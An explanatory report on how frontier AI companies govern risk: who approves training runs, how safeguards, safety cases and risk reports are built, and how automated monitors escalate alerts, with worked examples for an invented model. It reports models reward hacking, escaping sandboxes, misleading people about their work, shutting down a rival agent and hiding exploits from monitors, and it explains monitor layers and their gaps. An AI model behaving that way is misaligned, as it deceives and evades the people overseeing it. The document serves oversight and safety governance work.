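| Proposes | Not specified | Not specified | Head of research |
| Supplies evidence | Testing staff | Internal experts | Testers outside the research team |
| May object | Safety Advisory Group; any employee | Staff who review the Risk Report; any employee | Head of risk, who can delay the run for 14 days |
| Decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive |
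| Is told | Safety and Security Committee can see the process | Board and Trust, after approval | Board committee, before the run starts |
| Can reverse it | Board | Not specified, but the board can dismiss the chief executive | Board committee |

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy has a specific procedure for starting a training run, so their columns use the general rules, which fit a release better. OpenAI's framework mostly applies to deployments, although the company can schedule an assessment during development if it expects a severe risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a calendar, so a run could begin and end between two of them.

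OpenAI has begun to address this. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company eventually wants a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe. This would give the Safety Advisory Group something to examine while OpenAI could still cancel the run at little cost.

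### The conflict of interest

The executives who decide whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for revenue and release dates. This can distort a decision even if everyone is honest. Suppose that delaying Heron by a month would cost its developer $80 million in sales, and that a month's extra work on safeguards would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by 2 percentage points. The delay would prevent $200 million of expected damage, so it is worthwhile for society. But if an accident would cost the developer only $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the delay would save the company an expected $20 million, so an executive who considers only the company's accounts will release Heron on time.

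The executive will probably also look right in hindsight. The lost sales are certain and show up in the next quarter's results, while the accident most likely won't happen whatever the company does.

Both leading companies are under heavy commercial pressure. Anthropic's *Announcements* shows that the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and began presenting its share sale to investors the next day, when it also told them that it had met its threshold for automated research. Nothing suggests that the sale changed the finding, which was inconvenient for the company. Still, the same executives were responsible for the model, the sale and the finding within two days. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

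The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, attributes the July attack on Hugging Face to a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. No court has yet tested these allegations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. OpenAI added that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

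Executives sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in October 2026 between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode. Calvin listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its retreat from unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei replied with a list that included delaying the release of Mythos and filtering biology requests very aggressively. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions on Amodei's list were large sacrifices for Anthropic. These decisions are evidence of the current leaders' intentions, but a company needs rules that would also work under leaders who cared less about safety.

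### Reporting lines, vetoes and protected objections

One remedy is for the head of risk to report to a board committee that also decides their pay and dismissal. If the chief executive controls both, the head of risk has to weigh every objection against their own career. Direct access to the board also lets directors hear both sides of a disagreement.

A veto is a stronger remedy, but its effectiveness depends on who appoints the person holding it. If OpenAI made the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations binding but changed nothing else, a frustrated chief executive could wait for the one-year terms to end and appoint more agreeable members. Heron's developer gives its head of risk the more limited power to delay a run for 14 days, and only the board committee can end the delay early. The chief executive still makes the final decision, but the board has time to intervene before it takes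 effect.

Staff lower down need protection as well, because they often notice problems first. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive these reports does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about the officer must also go to a board member. Every quarter, the board receives an update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public.

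Employees also need information before they can object. Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 of its employees, who can compare it with the public version. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework and promises to investigate, but the framework gives much less detail about who receives a complaint.

California's SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. The law also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. Employees who do other work have less protection under this law, even if they see something alarming.

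Outside assessors could give staff another route. At OpenAI, however, assessors must involve the company before having any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Would a separate function help?

Banks offer the best evidence against relying on the three lines model. Many that needed rescuing in 2008 already used it. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities were blurred, that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money, and that much of the work had turned into box-ticking.

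An AI company could easily repeat this. Its auditors might confirm that every form is signed without noticing that the test on the form stopped being informative two models ago. The people best able to notice are usually researchers, and a risk function kept separate from research will struggle to hire them or keep their knowledge current. OpenAI's use of senior staff from across the company and Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer are reasonable answers to this problem, though both reduce independence. Moving researchers into the risk function for a year or two, with a guaranteed job afterwards, would preserve more independence.

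Delay is another problem. OpenAI releases models more often than it used to, and a committee that needs a month for each would either hold up harmless updates or start approving them without reading them. The Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, and it can handle urgent risks on a fast track. No committee can respond to an alert within minutes, so OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a job themselves, according to Help Net Security.

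These objections are good reasons to limit formal review to the few decisions that matter most, such as large training runs and first use by staff, but they are weaker reasons to leave those decisions to the chief executive alone. The banks' risk managers failed largely because they lacked status. Reporting to the board and having the power to delay decisions would give risk managers more status.

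A company can also check whether its risk function still influences decisions by counting how often it objected, how often its objections changed a decision and how often an executive overrode them. If Heron's head of risk approves 40 proposals in a row without changing any, the board should find out whether the proposals were unusually good or were approved without being read.

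## How are safeguards chosen and judged sufficient?

Once decision-makers accept a finding about risk, they have to choose a response. They can change the model's training, limit what it can access, block some uses, monitor it, restrict who can use it, delay its release or abandon it. Developers usually combine several safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The main options

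Changing the training comes closest to removing the hazard itself. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs that Claude Mythos Preview was reward hacking, or finding loopholes that earned a high score without doing the task as intended, and discarded three days of training. In April it stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while it reviewed them. More than 10% had loopholes, broken instructions, wrong settings or similar faults, according to @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*.

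To test how much the loopholes mattered, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack internal systems and change how it was scored. It had not behaved this badly before the extra training. Repairing the tasks could therefore prevent several kinds of misbehavior, but it takes weeks, and Anthropic does not think reward hacking is the only cause.

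A developer can also run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the model can use. A sandbox works whatever the model is trying to do, as long as the model can't get around those limits. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes after the July 2026 incident, and Help Net Security reported that the work caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research.

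Filters block harmful requests or answers, usually with separate AI models called classifiers, but they also block some legitimate use. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic sets its biology filters to miss very little, so they also block a significant amount of legitimate work. Biologists joke about the filters, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

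Monitoring disrupts people less, because the activity goes ahead while another system or a person checks for problems. At OpenAI, it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. Unless a monitor can also block actions, it can only limit harm that has already begun.

Restricting access can give people outside the company time to prepare. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for cyberdefense, until June. This let many companies secure their systems before such models became widely available, though Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result.

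A developer can also withhold a model entirely, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to reduce the model's risks. Even cancelling a launch doesn't address the risks from copies that staff continue to use.

| Option | Main cost | How quickly it works | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the training | Research time, and perhaps some useful abilities | Weeks or months | A model with the dangerous ability or tendency |
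| Limit what the model can reach | Engineering work and a less useful model | Hours to cut a connection, months to rebuild systems | A model with access to whatever the barrier protected |
| Filter use | Refusals of legitimate requests | Days or weeks | A user with harmful help |
| Monitor | Computing power and staff time | Days or weeks | Harm that nobody notices |
| Restrict access | Lost sales and lost benefits to others | At once | A hostile user with the full model |
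| Delay or abandon | All sales of the model | At once | Copies inside the company, which someone could steal |

### Choosing for Heron

When a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is, it should favor choices it can undo. The developer can loosen a filter that proves too strict in an afternoon, but it can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

In the earlier calculation, Heron's safeguards had to remove 94% of the added risk of a deadly cyberattack. The developer's staff make three proposals.

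| Proposal | Risk it removes by itself | Time needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requests about hacking | 80% | 2 weeks | Blocks 2% of legitimate security work |
| Verify the identity of customers who do security work | 70% | 1 month | Drives some customers away |
| Retrain Heron to refuse | 60% | 3 months | Delays the next model |

None of these safeguards is enough alone. The filter leaves 20% of the risk, and verification would leave 30% of that, or 6% of the original risk. Together they would meet the requirement with no margin for error. Adding the retraining would leave 2.4% but would mean waiting three months.

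After one month, the research director releases Heron to 50 verified security companies with the filter on, and delays the general release until the retraining is done. If something goes wrong in the meantime, she can withdraw access within a day.

Her figures depend on verification working as well on attackers who get past the filter as on everyone else, and it may not. For example, if the company loosens the filter for verified customers, a criminal who steals one customer's password gets past both safeguards.

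### When layers fail together

Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases. If they fail independently, all three miss the same case only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that a shared fault, such as a wrong setting, disables all three in 5% of cases. The share of cases that get through is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051

or about 1 in 20. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault. A fourth safeguard that relied on the same setting would lower the total only from 5.10% to 5.01%, while halving the shared fault would lower it to about 2.6%. A developer in this position should look for the fault before buying another layer.

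Anthropic had a fault of this kind for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. Hiring more people to review flagged conversations would not have helped, because none reached the reviewers.

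Developers also remove layers of protection on purpose. To measure a model's full hacking ability, testers have to turn off the safeguards that would make it refuse, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection. Anthropic's models were running without those safeguards in three incidents that the company disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access and they entered real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

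@IT reports that Anthropic concluded it should not have relied on a single layer of protection. It added classifiers that detect attempts to leave the sandboxed test environment, block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. These classifiers can still work if the sandbox is misconfigured.

Measuring one safeguard is easier than measuring how several fail together. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes testing whether automated attackers that adapted their methods as they went could recover the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. This is a large improvement, but both the model and its safeguards had changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. To learn about faults that safeguards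 share, a developer could switch off one safeguard in a controlled test, plant some harmful cases and count how many the others catch.

### OpenAI's layers at each stage

The July incident led OpenAI to conclude that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. The scheme it published in November 2026 has four layers: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. How much OpenAI relies on each layer changes as a model moves from research to use by staff and then by the public.

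| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Potentially the internet, staff messages, code and company infrastructure | Alignment, controls in the surrounding system and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' computers and data | Alignment and controls in the surrounding system |

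During research, the sandbox restricts what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and an outer barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. On 20 September, however, a research model got past the network isolation then in place and gained limited internet access, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

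Once staff use a model for practical work, OpenAI can no longer isolate it as completely. ITHome reports that OpenAI's safeguards at that stage focus on data leaks, attempts to get around security restrictions, and sensitive information being sent to unauthorised destinations.

The safety review between stages has to establish whether the combined protections are sufficient, given what the model can do and what it will have access to. Evidence from the earlier stage may not help much. If Heron spent two months in a sandbox without escaping, either the sandbox held or Heron never tried to leave, and neither is good evidence about what Heron will do with access to the company's email. The reviewers would need tests in a realistic copy of the email system, and perhaps a trial with a few closely monitored users.

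The scheme therefore relies more on alignment as the model gains more access, even though alignment is harder to check than a sandbox. Engineers can test a sandbox by attacking it, but a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. This reliance is hard to avoid because a fully isolated model is of little use to anyone outside the research team, so the review before internal deployment needs the strongest evidence about the model's behavior.

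OpenAI also measures how reliably monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. If a new model mentions its intentions less often, monitoring weakens at all three stages, even if the monitors stay the same.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, which gives reviewers something specific to examine. OpenAI eventually wants this kind of argument for its training runs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone must first decide how much risk is acceptable.

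A useful case has a claim, an argument, evidence and conditions under which it lapses. Heron's developer might write this one for internal use.

| Part | Heron's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff can use Heron to review code for three months with an acceptable risk of serious damage to company systems. |
| Argument | To cause such damage, Heron would have to get a harmful change past two engineers or reach settings that its account cannot open. |
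| Evidence | Engineers caught 196 of 200 harmful changes that testers had planted. Testers spent two weeks trying to reach the settings and failed. |
| Lapses if | Heron gets new permissions, the company installs a new version, or someone finds a way to approve a change alone. |

A critic can now make a specific objection, for example that Heron could write harmful changes that are harder to notice than the ones the testers planted. The argument is the part people most often leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Without an argument, readers can't tell why the evidence should support the claim.

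Safety cases formally entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them. Engineers begin a case early in a system's development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term without enough of this practice. Most AI safety cases are arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines too, but consider them safe mainly because of decisions made throughout the design.

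Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which a company writes a case to justify a decision it has already made. Greenblatt, a critic from the AI alignment community whom they discuss, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case requires collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's concern still applies at a company with a release date, because the people who write the case usually want it to support the release.

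### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 partly address both criticisms. They apply to training rather than release, and they require someone to argue the other side. They also call for safety documentation that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.

The Indian Express lists many of the technical measures. Staff and AI agents should check training tasks for loopholes, and scoring should penalise models that exploit them. Developers should track how often a model recognises tests and decide what rates would block progress. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also use saved copies of the model to attack its own sandbox, and store records of its activity where nobody can alter them.

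The organisational rules are just as important. As Bu Shuqing explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for gaps in the safety case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI considers safety in performance reviews.

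These vetoes give the head of safety more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise under the Preparedness Framework. Two of the three named reviewers work in research and probably want most runs to go ahead, but a single objection can stop a run. The dissenting report could be an equally strong check if its writer has enough time and access to find real faults and is not penalized for delaying a colleague's project.

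Under the guidelines, a plan for pausing all affected runs should take effect immediately if staff find a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate a safety case.

OpenAI acknowledges that its safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and attributes the gap to the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI ability. An aircraft engineer can calculate the load at which a wing will break and then confirm it on a test rig, but nobody can calculate whether a model will deceive its users after another month of training.

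In September, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. Because they do not cover internal or external deployment, they are also open to Feakins and colleagues' objection that separate cases for separate stages can miss how decisions at one stage affect the next. For example, a loophole in a training task may cause no trouble until the model has access to staff accounts.

Outside assessors will examine some of the same questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because finding no subversion means little if models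 can plan it undetected.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a practical example of a long argument of this kind. The format began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by a model would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The August 2026 report covers models that existed on 15 July, and its section on misalignment concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2.

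In that section, Anthropic considers how a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. It describes eight ways this could happen. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, groups them into pairs. A model could deliberately do poor safety research or sabotage particular studies. It could plant hidden flaws in code or training data to help later models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

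#### The chain of claims

Anthropic separates known misalignment, which staff have reason to think exists, from two unknown kinds. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, so tests should reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in particular situations, so tests could miss it. For each kind, Anthropic treats risk as the product of three factors, which it describes in words rather than numbers: the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

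| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have observed it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Probability and harm together: low (claim 4) | See previous column | Low (claim 5) |

Two further claims cover everything else. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways capture the risk sufficiently, and claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low.

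Most of these depend on claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against their developer without leaving evidence that staff would detect. For example, Anthropic supports claim 3 by arguing that it saw no severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models with similar training. It also cites experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned and they misbehaved in obvious ways, although it became less confident in this evidence after the Hugging Face incident. Both arguments would be much weaker if models could hide misalignment well.

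Part of claim 5 also assumes that each harmful attempt has an independent chance of being detected. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many such attempts, many of them where monitors operate, and that staff would detect at least one and could then prevent the harm. If each attempt had a 10% chance of detection and the model needed 50 attempts, the chance of catching at least one would be about 99.5%. But if all 50 attempts exploited the same gap in the monitoring, staff might catch none of them.

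#### Confidence, internal review and limitations

Anthropic reasoned that the risk through the eight pathways is very low, but it raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" because it had become less certain. @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* links the change to Mythos 5's behavior in tests, where it misled people about the quality of its work and, in one experiment, shut down a competing AI agent.

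Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from external use less likely than harm from internal use. The report therefore describes how the company reviews a model before internal deployment. A small internal trial can add evidence at this stage, and Zvi Mowshowitz considers such trials valuable if Anthropic monitors them properly.

Anthropic lists four main limitations:

- models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes;
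- their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger;
- they may recognise tests more often than it believes;
- some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

Models may also know more about how Anthropic monitors them than its researchers think, as Kumari notes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. That would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps.

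Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. A mistake about covert capabilities would therefore act like the shared fault in the example of three safeguards. If Anthropic were 95% sure of claim 1, most of the risk might come from the 5% chance that it is false, because the other claims would then offer little protection.

The evidence was also incomplete when Anthropic published the report on 14 August. Ten days earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records. In a strict safety case, such an incident would be a reason to check whether the claims about known misalignment still held.

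#### METR's review and other criticism

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method behind the misalignment section but agreed that the risk was low. A weak argument can still reach the right conclusion, but the same reasoning may fail in the next report, when the models will be more capable.

Mowshowitz doubts that staff would notice dangerous behavior among the milder misbehavior they already tolerate. He points out that Anthropic found its three internet incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. He rejects claim 6 because pervasive misalignment that had escaped detection would probably have escaped the safeguards too. He also rejects claim 7 because Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then explained how it would deal with each, which is weak evidence that it could deal with one it had not thought of.

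He would also define the danger more broadly. Anthropic's analysis covers intentional harm but not honest mistakes or careless work. He thinks much of the damage at OpenAI in July was incidental to what the models were trying to do. A company could satisfy all eight claims and still have that kind of accident.

The LessWrong post also finds the support for claims 7 and 8 unsatisfying. It describes much of the report's reasoning as treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. This is reasonable when a search would almost certainly have found a problem if one existed. The strength of Anthropic's case therefore depends on how good its searches are, which outsiders mostly cannot check.

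METR also had limited means of checking this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. METR expects different terms for future reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested its own outside review but had not done so when the report came out.

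Reviewers who read only a company's own account can find gaps in its reasoning, but they cannot check whether its monitors work as described. METR's staff agreed that the misalignment risk is low, but their conclusion holds only if Anthropic's description of its models and safeguards is accurate. They had far more information for their 11-week study of Anthropic's research pace.

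## What happens each day between formal reviews?

A risk report or a safety case describes a model as it was on a particular date. In the following weeks, engineers connect the model to new tools, staff find new uses for it, and monitors send alerts at night and on weekends. Someone has to notice when one of these events undermines the last formal decision. Much of this work is clerical, but a company that neglects it can lose the benefit of a careful review within a month.

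### The risk register

Staff need one place to look up which risks the company has accepted and who is responsible for each. Companies in many industries use a risk register for this. The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, might keep these entries while its staff use the model on the company's code.

| Risk | Owner | Safeguard | Warning sign | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
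| Heron gets a harmful change into the company's code | Head of engineering | Two engineers approve every change | A change with only one approval | 1 March |
| Heron connects to the internet during training | Head of infrastructure | An isolated network | Any outside connection | Every Monday |
| Reviewers overlook a serious alert | Head of safety | A queue ranked by urgency | More than 20 unread alerts at 6 p.m. | Every day |

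Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the work. A risk register covers the same four areas, one risk at a time.

The warning sign has to be something staff can observe. "Unusual behavior" is too vague because two engineers could look at the same log and disagree about whether it had happened. The owner also has to be someone who still does the job. If the head of infrastructure leaves and nobody updates the register, the next alert about an outside connection may go to a closed email account.

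OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not mention a register, but the warning-sign column would suit the conditions under which the company expects its justification for a model's risks to fail, because someone would then have to check them.

### When a change reopens a decision

For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI commits to reassessing a model's risks if it has reasonable grounds to think its reasons for accepting them no longer hold. For example, further training may materially change what the model can do, new uses or connections to other systems may materially increase the risk, or a serious incident may occur. OpenAI then updates the model report as appropriate.

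OpenAI also "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. That wording allows but does not require the tests, and the framework does not name anyone who must watch for such changes.

At Heron's developer, the engineer who requests a change answers four questions: will Heron be able to do anything new, will it have access to anything new, will any safeguard work less well, and will different people use it? If every answer is no, the change goes ahead and the engineer records it. If any answer is yes, the owner of the affected risk compares the change with the existing approval.

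Three requests arrive in one week. The first speeds up a slow page in Heron's interface, and it proceeds without further review. The second would let Heron install software. Because this is a new permission, the safety case for internal use lapses until the company has assessed the change.

The third request would run 20 copies of Heron at once instead of one. The engineer answers no to all four questions because each copy has the same abilities and access as before. The head of engineering disagrees because two people have to approve every change to the code, and they cannot read 20 times as many changes with the same care. This review is one of the main safeguards, and it would get weaker even though its rules stayed the same.

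Small changes also add up. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University warns that an agent can gradually end up doing far more than anyone approved, without any one moment looking like an incident. Suppose Heron starts with access to three systems and gets one more every two weeks. After six months it has access to 16. An owner who compares each request with the previous week's access will approve them all, so the owner should compare each request with the last formal approval instead.

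Problems found in ordinary use can also lead a company to reopen a decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. A limited group of staff had begun to use it, and it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring before it restored limited access. The earlier approval may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but the company now had better evidence.

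### How an alert reaches a person

Staff raise some concerns. In September 2026, OpenAI set out a process for its researchers to report misaligned behavior to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Staff can report only what they notice, and no person watches most of what agents do, so developers use automated monitors for the rest.

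NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system OpenAI had in October. Small classifiers first inspect patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further check compares the agent's own record with network logs and other outside evidence before the system alerts a person.

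Each step takes more resources than the one before it and handles fewer cases. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the first step and go to the AI reviewer. It checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. A long turn can therefore leave a long gap between checks, and OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

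The system sorts alerts by what people need to do about them. Security investigators look for events that may need an immediate response, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. Alignment investigators look for behavior that is worth studying but can wait. Without this distinction, engineers on call overnight would also have to read alerts about less urgent behavior, such as an agent exaggerating its progress.

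Minor alerts can still matter in large numbers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks flags throughout a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify it. If Heron's monitors flagged 2 in every 10,000 tasks at the start of a run and 12 in every 10,000 two weeks later, the research director would have a reason to look at the training even if each case were trivial.

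When a monitor catches misbehavior during training, OpenAI leaves the model's score unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. It is concerned that penalizing flagged behavior could teach models to hide it, which is also why it keeps automated graders away from a model's reasoning. OpenAI has already observed agents that continued to exploit scoring loopholes while concealing this in their reasoning. The policy helps keep the monitor effective but leaves some bad examples in training, which seems reasonable as long as staff repair the faulty tasks.

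### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives unusually detailed figures on this work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action, usually within seconds, before the agent could carry it out. It analysed more than 1 billion decisions during the month and blocked about 1 in 47,000.

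1,000,000,000 ÷ 47,000 ≈ 21,000 blocks in the month

That is almost 700 a day, or one every two minutes.

After the agents have acted, a second system examines their records, partly to find problems that develop slowly or involve several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent go to people.

100,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000 flags for each human review

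Business Today adds that the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. It must therefore process between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, and a person sees about one in every 1 million to 2 million. Other AI systems do nearly all of the reviewing, and the staff depend on them to rank the cases correctly.

The blocking rate of 1 action in 47,000 could come from a strict monitor watching well-behaved agents or a lax monitor watching badly behaved ones. Telling which would require knowing how many of the 21,000 blocks were mistakes and how many harmful actions got through. Anthropic wants other developers to publish how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often they flag behavior, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These figures would be useful, but none of them measures how many harmful actions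 a monitor misses.

### Missed cases and overloaded reviewers

If a person needed half an hour to read each flagged transcript, reading 100,000 a week would take 50,000 hours, the work of about 1,250 full-time reviewers. Reading 50 a week would take 25 hours. A developer can choose any number in between, but the right one isn't obvious.

Reviewing more cases finds more problems only if reviewers keep paying attention. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) compare the task with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They report that 71% of security operations center staff experience burnout.

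Suppose Heron's monitors also flag 100,000 transcripts a week, and 20 of them show something serious. The ranking is good but not perfect, so the developer finds more of the 20 when people review more transcripts.

| Transcripts sent to people each week | Serious cases among them | False alarms for each serious case | Hours needed at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 3 | 25 |
| 500 | 17 | 28 | 250 |
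| 5,000 | 19 | 262 | 2,500 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The developer has two reviewers, who work a combined 80 hours a week. With 50 transcripts, they can spend half an hour on each and recognise a serious case 95% of the time, so they find about 11 of the 12 serious cases. With 500, they have less than ten minutes for each and recognise only 60% of serious cases. They then find about 10 of the 17, slightly fewer than when they had a tenth as many transcripts.

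The developer could hire five more reviewers, but improving the queue may be cheaper. If one broken tool produces 3,000 nearly identical flags, software can group them into a single case. A better ranking would also move some of the eight serious cases that reviewers never see into the top 50.

The developer first has to find out that those eight cases exist. OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity that its first set of classifiers did not flag and sends it for review. If the sample turned up three real problems in a week, the best estimate would be that the classifiers had missed about 60. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be 20 or 150, but even a rough estimate is much better than assuming that unflagged activity is harmless.

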